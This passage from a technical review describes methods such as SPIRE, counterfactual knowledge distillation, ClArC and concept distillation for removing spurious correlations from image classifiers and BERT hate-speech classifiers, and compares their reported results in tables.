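In photographs, the confounder is often an object, which is harder to replace than a grey square. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents a method for this case, called SPIRE. A network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined, detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people, but only 41.2% in pictures without people. When SPIRE removed the people from pictures that also showed a racket, the network's prediction changed 63% of the time. A person then decides whether such a pattern is valid, once for the whole dataset.

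SPIRE corrects the network by adding edited pictures until rackets and people occur independently. Suppose that 90 of 200 pictures show both, 90 show neither, 10 show only a racket and 10 show only people. SPIRE makes 80 new racket-only pictures, 40 by removing people and 40 by inserting rackets. It makes 80 new people-only pictures in the same way, which brings all four groups to 90. Adding or removing a racket changes the correct label here, because the label records whether the picture contains one.

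The symmetry prevents the edits from creating a new confounder. Removing an object can leave a grey box, and if SPIRE only removed people from racket pictures, every grey box would indicate a racket. Since it removes equal numbers of rackets and people, a box is equally likely to appear with or without a racket.

Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't. They calculated it on a balanced mix of unedited pictures, in which the confounder gives no advantage. On the full COCO collection, SPIRE found 29 suspicious patterns, and correcting them raised the score from 46.2 to 47.3. The gain was much larger for a network that relied on aeroplanes to distinguish runways from streets. Its score rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on the balanced mix but fell from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original data.

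Editing a few objects can't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE could not balance the grey boxes in that task. It removed aeroplanes from the pictures that had them and added them to the rest, which left the boxes correlated with runways. The network still improved greatly on unedited pictures, so it can't have relied very heavily on the boxes.

Inserting the confounder matters as much as removing it. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used the ISIC skin photographs, in which coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. They erased the patches from the training images, filled the gaps with artificial skin and retrained the network. To test it, they pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions and measured sensitivity, the share of cancers the network found.

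| Training images | Sensitivity without patches | With pasted patches |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.886 | 0.191 |
| Patches erased | 0.839 | 0.512 |

The retrained network still missed many more cancers when a patch was present. The patches weren't hiding anything important, since filling the same areas with artificial skin barely changed the predictions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were unfamiliar to the network. Its training data contained no patches, so it had no examples showing that they are irrelevant. CAIPI's randomised squares provide such examples, because many shades appear with the same label.

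### Altering an image until the prediction changes

CAIPI can replace only what someone has noticed and marked. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead searches for a realistic alteration to an input that changes the model's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the alteration was a valid reason for the change. Bender, Anders and colleagues introduced CFKD in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

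The original problem came from toxicology, where laboratories count follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in microscope images of rat ovaries. Growing follicles differ from primordial ones in the number of cell layers around the egg. They are usually bigger too, and in the dataset published later, size alone gives the right class for 82% of the 1,507 images. Heat maps did not reveal which feature the classifier used. When a generator altered the images to change the classifier's prediction, it changed the follicle's size, which showed that size was the confounder. Nobody could have marked size as a separate region of the image, because size and the number of cell layers are both properties of the same follicle.

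On a decoy picture of an ankle boot, one round of CFKD would work like this:

1. The program chooses a wrong label as the target, such as "sandal".
2. A generative model, a network that produces realistic images, encodes the picture as a list of numbers. The program adjusts these numbers step by step to raise the classifier's probability for "sandal", and the generative model turns the result back into a picture.
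3. A teacher compares the two pictures. If the boot has become a sandal, the result is a true counterfactual. If only the square has changed, it is a false one.
4. The program adds the false counterfactual to the training set with the label "ankle boot" and retrains the classifier.

A false counterfactual is the same kind of counterexample that CAIPI makes, but nobody has to suspect the square beforehand. The 2023 algorithm also adds true counterfactuals, with the target label, whereas *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that adds only the false ones.

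In 2023, the search continued until the classifier gave the target label a probability of 0.8. An image that only just changes the prediction lies close to the classifier's existing boundary, so training on it moves the boundary very little. If the search goes too far, though, the altered image may no longer resemble the original.

When the held-out data are confounded too, Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy to choose among the models from different rounds of CFKD. Feedback accuracy is the share of altered validation images in which the teacher considers the change valid. In their experiments on photographs of faces, it rose and fell with accuracy on unconfounded test data, while ordinary validation accuracy did not.

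### Results on five datasets

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested a version with a newer generator on five datasets:

- **Square:** the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the network has to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, and the confounder is the opacity of a copyright tag.
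- **Blond:** the network has to recognise blond hair in the same photographs, and the confounder is the person's sex.
- **Camelyon17:** the network has to find cancer in tissue images, and the confounder is the hospital that supplied them.
- **Follicles:** the network has to distinguish the two follicle types, and the confounder is size.

On the first four, they used 1,000 images and set the correlation between label and confounder to 0.96. The table shows average group accuracy (the mean over the four combinations of label and confounder) in per cent. A network that uses only the confounder scores 50.

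| Dataset | No correction | DiffAug | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

DiffAug alters images with the same generative model but doesn't target the classifier's weaknesses. DFR retrains the last layer with more weight on rare combinations, and RR-ClArC penalises the model's sensitivity to a direction in its activations. CFKD did best on every dataset except Camelyon17, but its lead on Blond was only 1.6 points, and the published table doesn't include the spread across runs.

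CFKD has an advantage when the confounder is perfectly correlated with the label, because it can generate images of each rare combination of confounder and label, while DFR needs at least a few to start with. CFKD still worked on Square and Smiling in this case, where neither DFR nor RR-ClArC was applicable.

CFKD helped less when the network already had good features. On Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the representation from UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. CFKD raised the classifier's accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, while DFR reached 73.6%.

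### Who judges the alterations?

In most of these experiments, the teacher was an oracle, a second network trained on an extended dataset without the artificial correlation. If an alteration changes the classifier's prediction but not the oracle's, CFKD treats the alteration as false. The oracle makes large experiments repeatable, but it is a generous substitute for an expert because it is trained on data that a developer with a confounded dataset lacks. The 2023 paper calls the oracle unsuitable for real use, since anyone with such data should train the classifier on them.

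The oracle also makes the comparison in the table harder to interpret. The other correction methods received the correct group for every image, which Bender and colleagues describe as a disadvantage for CFKD. But the oracle was trained on unconfounded data, and its judgements passed some of what it had learned to the classifier. CFKD helped even when the training data contained no artificial correlation. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign that it removed other, unknown confounders, but the oracle's better training data could also explain it.

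An oracle can judge thousands of pairs by the same criterion, and it may react to differences that no person can see. But in the 2023 tests on hair colour, it was right on only 91% of the test images, and an expert might do better on unusual pictures.

The 2025 study compared four teachers on the Square data, with a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round of CFKD. The teachers were the oracle, a human, a program that checked whether the changes fell inside a mask of the core feature, and a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random. The first three improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. With the random teacher, accuracy fell to chance.

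So the content of the feedback mattered, unlike in the HINT experiments, where random marks worked as well as correct ones. But random judgements also mislabel some images, so this control doesn't show how much the alterations help without judgement. DiffAug, which has no teacher, is a better test of that. It gained 11.8 points on Smiling, compared with 28.3 for CFKD, so added variety alone could account for a sizeable part of CFKD's improvement there.

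Evidence from human teachers on realistic images is more limited. In 2023, a human judged three rounds of 100 altered follicle images. Afterwards, the generator changed the classifier's prediction by removing cell layers instead of changing the follicle's size, which suggests that the classifier had switched to the valid feature. There was no unconfounded test set for measuring the classifier's accuracy.

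### Editing radiographs

Medical image generators can alter features that no one could cut out of a picture. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a tool that adds a disease to a chest X-ray according to a text prompt. The confounder here is another disease, because networks that test for several conditions at once often raise their estimates for all of them when one is present. For example, adding any one of the other tested conditions to a normal X-ray raised the pneumonia and oedema predictions of Google's ElixrB model by 58 to 75 percentile points.

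People gave feedback on the generator, not on individual training images. A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, from the later tests.

The readers also recorded side effects of the edits. When prompted to add oedema (fluid in the lungs), the generator also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes oedema. These rates became training labels, so an X-ray edited to show oedema was also labelled 92% likely to show an enlarged heart.

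The researchers trained a network on about 65,000 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of a published network trained only on real NIH images. Neither network was trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection.

| Condition | NIH, real only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
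| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Adding an unrelated disease also had much less effect on the new network's predictions. The gains in AUC are harder to attribute to this change because the two networks came from different teams with different training procedures. The generator had also learned from X-rays taken at a Boston hospital, so its images gave the new network indirect access to additional data.

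Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their classifier had to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs. The confounder was the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs for patients too ill to stand. Beam direction affects the whole image, so a mask would be useless. They varied the correlation between direction and disease in the training data, then used a generator to produce an X-ray of each patient from the other direction.

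With the strongest correlation, changing the direction changed the uncorrected classifier's diagnosis in 59.3% of cases. After training with the altered images, the rate fell to 11.5%, close to that of a classifier trained without the correlation. The rate was higher when the rare combinations were duplicated or when ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation were used instead. The measurement uses generated images, so it depends on the generator changing the direction and nothing relevant to the disease.

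### When the edits are wrong

A search that edits pixels directly can alter a prediction through changes too small for a human teacher to see, so the teacher can't judge them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls the result an adversarial example and distinguishes it from a counterfactual, which has to remain a plausible image. Generative models reduce the problem of invisible changes, but *RoentMod* warns that its edited X-rays may still contain subtle changes that human readers miss.

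Whether CFKD works can depend on the generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced their generator with three older ones, accuracy on Camelyon17 stayed at 55.3% with one and fell to 48.4% and 50.8% with the other two. They attribute such failures to searches that never reach the target, too little variety, and a preference for changes that affect few pixels.

Generators can also have confounders. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier method sometimes added dark patches to women's chins when used to make them look older. Beards are correlated with age in the photographs of men, and the method applied this correlation to women. Training on images like these could strengthen a confounder instead of removing it.

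An edit that damages the core feature makes the label wrong. When Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches into 492 photographs of malignant lesions, they had to discard 131 because the patch covered part of the lesion. Removing a confounding feature can also fail by leaving it in the image. Their masks sometimes missed the edge of a patch, and the program used to fill the gap with skin could restore the patch from the remaining pixels. They enlarged the masks to prevent this.

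Edits can introduce new cues even when each image looks convincing. Every X-ray edited by RoentMod had exactly one added disease, and the network trained on them began to underestimate other diseases whenever one disease was present. Generating images with several diseases might prevent this. In the skin photographs, only benign images contained artificial skin, so a network could have learned to use it as a cue. Nauta and colleagues found little sign of this, but suggest adding artificial skin to random areas in images of both classes if it occurs.

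The time and data required depend mainly on the generator and the teacher. CAIPI needs no generator, and it took less training time than any of the penalties in the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues. RoentMod needs up to two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so its 160,000 edits would take at most about 89 hours. Training a generator from scratch also requires a lot of data, but adapting an existing one can reduce the amount needed. When Xing and colleagues used 5% of the NIH images, an adapted generator changed the beam direction successfully in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for one trained from scratch.

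A human teacher in CFKD normally has to judge every altered image. The 2023 paper reduces this work by grouping similar alterations on a two-dimensional map, where an expert can draw a box around a whole group and reject it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reduces it further, to one decision per direction of change in the generator's internal representation. This saves a lot of work if each direction changes only one property, but if a direction changes both the boot and the square, no single decision is right for both.

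## What if the confounder is not a region that can be marked?

In Color-MNIST, the coloured digits on which CDEP reached only 31%, the confounder is colour, which occupies the same pixels as the core feature and matches the classes only during training. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) reports that a simple convolutional network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 23% on the test images. The network classified a zero coloured like the training nines as a nine, but the Grad-CAM heat map lay on the zero, so someone checking the map would find nothing to mark.

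The glaucoma networks in *Mask of Truth* may have the same problem. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Heat maps from SHAP, a method that hides patches of an image and records how the prediction changes, highlighted the disc. The researchers also trained networks on photographs that showed only the disc. Slightly enlarging the visible area in the glaucoma images, but not in the healthy ones, raised the AUC from 0.78 to 1.0, so these networks responded strongly to size. The study suggests only that the network trained on whole photographs might have used disc size, a possibility that a heat map could not rule out.

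A person can still name the property that should not matter, such as colour or size. Turning that statement into a training signal requires a quantity inside the network that represents the property.

### Rules about named properties

Stammer and colleagues built a network that contains such quantities by design. Its first module converts a picture into a table with one row per object and one column per property, such as "cube", "large", "metal" or "grey". Its second module predicts the class from the table alone. An explanation method called integrated gradients scores each cell by adding up the gradients as the table changes from all zeros to its actual values. A person can then mark cells instead of pixels, and training applies a penalty to their scores.

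The dataset, CLEVR-Hans, consists of computer-generated scenes with several objects each. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes. Class 1 scenes contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training and validation data. Class 2 scenes contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the sphere is always metal in the training and validation data. In the test data, the large cube's colour and the small sphere's material vary. Class 3 has no confounder. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with confounders. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

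| Network and feedback | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, none | 99.6 | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional, masks of relevant objects | 99.7 | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Table-based, none | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Table-based, class rules | 100.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 |

Masks made the convolutional network's heat maps much clearer, but its test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 hardly changed. The grey cube is one of the relevant objects, so a mask can't mark its colour as irrelevant. On CLEVR-Hans7, masks raised accuracy by about five points.

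The class rules in the last row are much more informative than typical feedback. They were the true definitions of the classes, and a person who could write them down could classify the tables without training a model. Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule closer to what a user might give: never use the colour grey, for any object in any image. A program marked the whole grey column as irrelevant, and an RRR penalty reduced the gradient there. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the overall figure is the average of the three class accuracies, the other two classes lost about 13 points each on average. The results also varied by 6 to 8 points between runs after the correction, so the small overall gain could be chance.

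This approach needs a module that already recognises the property. Stammer and colleagues used one trained on scenes with labels for every property of every object, and few real datasets have such labels.

### Finding a direction for the confounder

An ordinary network has no column for grey, but its activations may still encode the colour. For each image, the activations of a layer with m neurons define a point in m-dimensional space. If images with a certain property tend to lie further along some direction in this space, that direction can stand for the property. A concept activation vector (CAV) estimates this direction. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to test how sensitive a network is to a concept. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues used them to correct networks as well.

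To fit a CAV for the coloured patches in skin photographs, a developer would take these steps:

1. Collect some photographs with a patch and some without.
2. Pass them through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the classifier's weights, one per neuron, as the vector.

The person only has to say which photographs contain a patch, not where it is, so the same procedure applies to properties without a location, such as brightness. It also needs few examples. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), Yan, Yu and colleagues found that the accuracy of these linear classifiers levelled off at around 75 examples of a concept. The developer also has to choose the layer, because early layers represent simple properties such as colour, while layers closer to the output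 represent more abstract ones (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, *Navigating Neural Space*, 2022).

### Editing the activations

Anders and colleagues call their framework Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Its projective version, P-ClArC, leaves the network's weights alone and edits the activations whenever the network makes a prediction. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give the formula as

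h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z⁻)

Here a is the list of activations for an image, v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and z⁻ is the average activation for images without the confounder. The formula subtracts vᵀ(a − z⁻), the image's distance from that average along v.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and z⁻ = (2, 4). A photograph with a patch has activations (9, 5), so it differs from the average by (7, 1). Its distance from the average along v is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Subtracting 5v = (3, 4) from the activations leaves (6, 1), which the later layers use to make their prediction. The photograph now has the average value along v, and its position perpendicular to v is unchanged.

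The augmentive version, A-ClArC, retrains the network while shifting the activations of images from all classes along v to the average value for images with the confounder. The confounder then no longer distinguishes the classes, so the later layers have to use other features. A-ClArC's edits resemble CAIPI's counterexamples, except that they change activations instead of pixels.

### Penalising sensitivity along the direction

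Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, replace these edits with a penalty. Their method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with the loss

L = L_label + λ(∇ₐf̃(a) · v)²

where f̃ is the part of the network after the chosen layer and ∇ₐf̃(a) lists how quickly the output changes with each activation. The product with v gives the rate of change as the activations move along the confounder's direction. RR-ClArC is thus a form of RRR with a direction in place of a mask.

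In the two-neuron example, a gradient of (2, 1) gives a sensitivity of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and a penalty of 4λ. Training could, for example, reduce the penalty to zero by changing the gradient to (4, −3). The output would still depend on both neurons, but small changes along v would no longer affect it.

When a network has several class outputs, Dreyer and colleagues add them up with random signs before taking the gradient, because this improved the correction. In a plain sum, a positive sensitivity in one class could cancel a negative one in another. They can also apply the penalty to a single class.

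P-ClArC edits activations while the network is in use, whereas RR-ClArC changes the weights of the later layers. RR-ClArC has to freeze the layers up to the one with the CAV, since the direction could otherwise shift during training. The activations at that layer therefore still encode the confounder exactly as before, and training changes only their effect on the output.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets. In three, they added a confounder to training images of one class: extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, a hidden message in the least significant bits of skin photographs, and a time stamp in photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. The fourth was a collection of celebrity photographs in which people with blond hair rarely wear collars. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. Each cell lists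 accuracy on clean images first, then on images with the confounder.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Skin | ImageNet | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| RRR | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
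| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

RRR did not reduce the model's reliance on the brightness of the X-rays, because its mask had to cover the whole image and so penalised the bones as much as the confounder. RR-ClArC recovered almost all of the lost accuracy on the X-rays, but only about half on the skin photographs. Dreyer and colleagues repeated the tests with two other architectures, and RR-ClArC was best or tied for best on the confounded images in all twelve combinations. It lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 5.5 points and took about 20% more training time than ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 73% more for RRR.

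They also report TCAV, the share of confounded images for which a small step along v raises the output. A score near 0.5 means the confounder has no consistent effect. On the X-rays, RR-ClArC lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.52. But TCAV uses the same direction as the penalty and ignores the size of each effect, so accuracy on confounded images is better evidence.

Restricting the penalty to one class helps when a property is a confounder for that class but a valid cue for another. For example, a model shouldn't use a time stamp to label a picture "tench" (a fish), but glowing digits are good evidence for "digital clock". P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced accuracy on digital clocks, scoreboards and similar classes, but RR-ClArC did not when Dreyer and colleagues applied it only to the tench output.

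### One rule for a whole skin-lesion dataset

Yan and colleagues combined CAVs with the kind of general rules that Stammer and colleagues used. Their system first groups images with similar Grad-CAM heat maps, and a person names the groups that show a confounder. In a large collection of skin photographs, these groups revealed dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hairs and air pockets. They then fitted a CAV for each of these confounders and for 12 properties that dermatologists use, with 70 positive and 70 negative examples per concept. The CAVs convert each photograph into 17 scores, which a small classifier uses to predict melanoma or benign. To apply a rule such as "never focus on rulers", the user marks one column of scores for the entire dataset, and an RRR penalty discourages the classifier from relying on that column.

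For the test, Yan and colleagues assembled ConfDerm, which has 3,576 real photographs in five subsets. In each subset, all training images of one class contain the same confounder, but the test images do not follow this pattern. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Confounder and its class | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | Concept scores with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
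| Dark borders, benign | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

For dark corners, the rule raised accuracy on melanomas from 23.5% to 85.0%. Since the two classes are the same size, accuracy on benign lesions must have fallen from about 98% to 81%, a drop worth accepting in cancer screening. The rule made little difference for air pockets, and the gain for rulers was smaller than the variation between runs.

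Converting the activations into concept scores did not help by itself, so the improvement came from adding the rule. However, the main experiments don't test a rule against a harmless concept, which would be the obvious control given Shrestha and colleagues' results with meaningless marks. The classifier also mattered a lot. On the dark-corner subset, a network with two small layers did as well as the classifier in the table, but a single linear layer with the same penalty scored 47.1%, worse than guessing.

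Yan and colleagues also applied the method to skin tone, using a CAV for dark skin. On a separate test set, the AUC for patients with the darkest skin rose from 0.579 to 0.600, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

### Taking the direction from another network

A CAV fitted in a confounded network may not separate the confounder from the class. If every zero in the training set is red, for example, the network may have no separate direction for red. In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) fitted a CAV to separate red patches from patches of other colours. They compared it with the activations for various images using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the confounded network, the similarity was −0.02 for both red patches and red zeros, so the CAV did not pick out red.

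Their solution takes the direction from DINO, a large network pretrained on many kinds of images. A small translation network learns to convert DINO's activations into those of the network that needs correcting. A CAV for red fitted to the translated activations had a similarity of 0.29 with red patches and −0.04 with red zeros. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tune the confounded network with the extra loss

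L_C = |cos(∇L, v)|

where ∇L is the gradient of a loss with respect to the activations at the chosen layer. In their main version, L measures how far an image's activations are from those typical of its class. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so the network can't lower L_C just by becoming less sensitive to everything, as it could with the squared penalty in RR-ClArC.

The table compares test accuracy in per cent. In Texture-MNIST, each digit class has its own texture during training.

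| Method | Color-MNIST, inverted | Texture-MNIST | Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1 | 11.2 | 52.8 |
| RRR | 0.1 | 11.4 | 99.0 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 10.2 | 97.2 |
| Concept loss, network's own CAV | 27.0 | 38.7 | 87.5 |
| Concept loss, CAV from DINO | 41.8 | 48.8 | 98.6 |
| The same plus an RRR-type penalty | 50.9 | 56.6 | 99.0 |

Concept Distillation has no advantage on Decoy MNIST, where a mask can describe the confounder completely. It clearly helps when the confounder is colour or texture, but even the best version misclassifies about half of the coloured digits. When the training photographs showed young women and old men, it raised the accuracy of gender recognition on old women and young men from 56.9% to 63.0%.

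The teacher network must represent the confounder separately from the class. Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing DINO as the teacher with a small network trained on Color-MNIST. Accuracy was 40.5% when 5% of the teacher's training digits had their class colour, but only 23.2% when 90% did, which is worse than using no teacher. Accuracy was also low (23.6%) with a teacher trained only on grey digits, because it had never been trained on colour.

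Gupta and colleagues also count a fall in the TCAV score for colour, from 0.52 to 0.21, as a reduction in bias. But if 0.5 is neutral, as Dreyer and colleagues assume, the score was close to neutral before the correction and further from it afterwards.

### When the direction is wrong

A linear classifier's weights can point in the wrong direction even if the network represents the confounder well. Training picks the weights that best separate the two sets of images, and those weights can involve neurons that the confounder does not affect.

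Suppose the confounder raises neuron 1 by 1 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged, so its true direction is (1, 0). Both neurons also vary together with something unrelated, such as lighting. The classifier can cancel this shared variation by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, which gives weights proportional to (1, −1). Projecting out this direction changes the confounder's effect from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Later layers can still detect the confounder, which now also affects neuron 2.

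Pahde and colleagues avoid this with a pattern-CAV. For each neuron, they divide the covariance between its activation and the concept label by the label's variance. When the label is yes or no, the result points from the average activation of images without the confounder to the average of those with it. In the example, the shared variation averages out and the pattern-CAV is (1, 0).

Researchers can check a CAV by adding the confounder to images and measuring how the activations change. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, pattern-CAVs had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for classifier weights. RR-ClArC also worked better with pattern-CAVs. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the confounder from those without, as Pahde and colleagues expected, so high accuracy at this task does not show that the direction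 is right. This is a reason for caution about the results of Yan and colleagues, who used classifier weights, and of Gupta and colleagues, who kept any CAV with a classification accuracy above 70%. Heat maps are not a reliable check either. On three of the datasets, they highlighted the confounder equally well for all types of CAV, although the directions differed greatly.

A difference between averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of images. If patches appear only next to benign lesions, a pattern-CAV for patches may partly represent "benign". Bareeva and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting CAVs to pairs of images that were identical except for the confounder. For a green box in synthetic pictures of birds, the pattern-CAV's similarity to the true change was 0.82 with such pairs and 0.56 with ordinary images. Classifier weights scored 0.10 and 0.04, respectively.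 Making these pairs, like making many counterexamples, requires a way to insert the confounder into an image.

### Correcting only when necessary

Even an accurate direction can carry core information. P-ClArC assumes that the network encodes everything else perpendicular to v, which would give all clean images the same value along v. Bareeva and colleagues found that these values varied considerably. In skin photographs, pale skin and white patches gave high values along the direction for light reflections, and both may matter for the diagnosis. Bareeva and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of the same problem with INLP, a related method for language models' internal features.

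In the earlier two-neuron example, a clean photograph of pale skin might have activations (5, 8). P-ClArC would change them to (2, 4), the average for all clean photographs, and erase everything that distinguished this photograph from the others.

Bareeva and colleagues added the green box to a third of the training pictures in one class of birds and changed those pictures' labels to the other class. P-ClArC raised a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on birds with boxes from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%. A network would get exactly these scores if it assigned every bird to the first class, which is the true class of all the test birds with boxes.

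Their alternative, R-ClArC, applies the projection only under certain conditions. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. If the condition holds, the program edits the activations and runs the later layers again. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class associated with the confounder, or that a separate detector has found the confounder in the image. For example, a network might use hurdles to recognise horses, and the direction for hurdles might overlap with the one for stripes. With the first condition, correcting only predictions of "horse" would leave the stripes available for recognising zebras.

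With a detector, the ResNet-18 bird network scored 97.6% on clean pictures and 97.0% on those with boxes. On two other architectures, neither P-ClArC nor R-ClArC removed the dependence on the box, and accuracy on pictures with boxes stayed below 28%.

Bareeva and colleagues also corrected skin-lesion networks for plasters, skin markings and reflections. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the first number for clean photographs and the second for the same test after they added a reflection to every photograph.

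| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| R-ClArC, class and detector | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Conditional correction prevented most of the damage to clean photographs. The class condition also improved accuracy on photographs with reflections for all three networks. Requiring both conditions was safer for clean photographs overall, but it left ResNet-18 almost as vulnerable to reflections as before. If the detector misses a reflection, the prediction is not corrected, which helps explain why P-ClArC did best on VGG-16 when every photograph contained a reflection. When the condition holds, R-ClArC applies the same projection as P-ClArC and can still erase core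 information from that image.

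## How does this work with text and language models?

In text, a single list of words can cover the confounders in a whole dataset, whereas a mask for images has to follow the confounder from one image to the next. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used such a list to correct hate-speech classifiers in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Posts that attack a group usually name it, so words like "Muslim", "gay" and "black" predict the hate-speech label. As a result, one of their classifiers labelled a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech.

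They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them hateful. To compile the list, they trained a simple linear classifier on word counts and picked out 25 group names from the words with the largest weights. They then added an explanation penalty to BERT's loss:

L = L_label + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the group names in a post, and φ(w) estimates how much the word w adds to the hate score. To calculate φ(w), a method called sampling and occlusion (SOC) uses a language model to replace the words around w with plausible alternatives. It then blanks out w in each version and averages the drop in the score.

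This averaging lets the classifier keep using a group name in ways that depend on context. Suppose a name raises the hate score by 2 next to an insult and lowers it by 2 in a neutral sentence. If the sampled neighbours produce both kinds of context equally often, φ(w) is 0 and there is no penalty. A simpler method, input occlusion (OC), keeps the original neighbours. It would give a penalty of 4α in each sentence and push the classifier to ignore the name.

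The table shows the F1 score on Gab posts and the accuracy on 12,500 New York Times articles, both in per cent. The articles contain the same group names, and the team assumed that none were hate speech.

| Method | F1, Gab | Accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| OC penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
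| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

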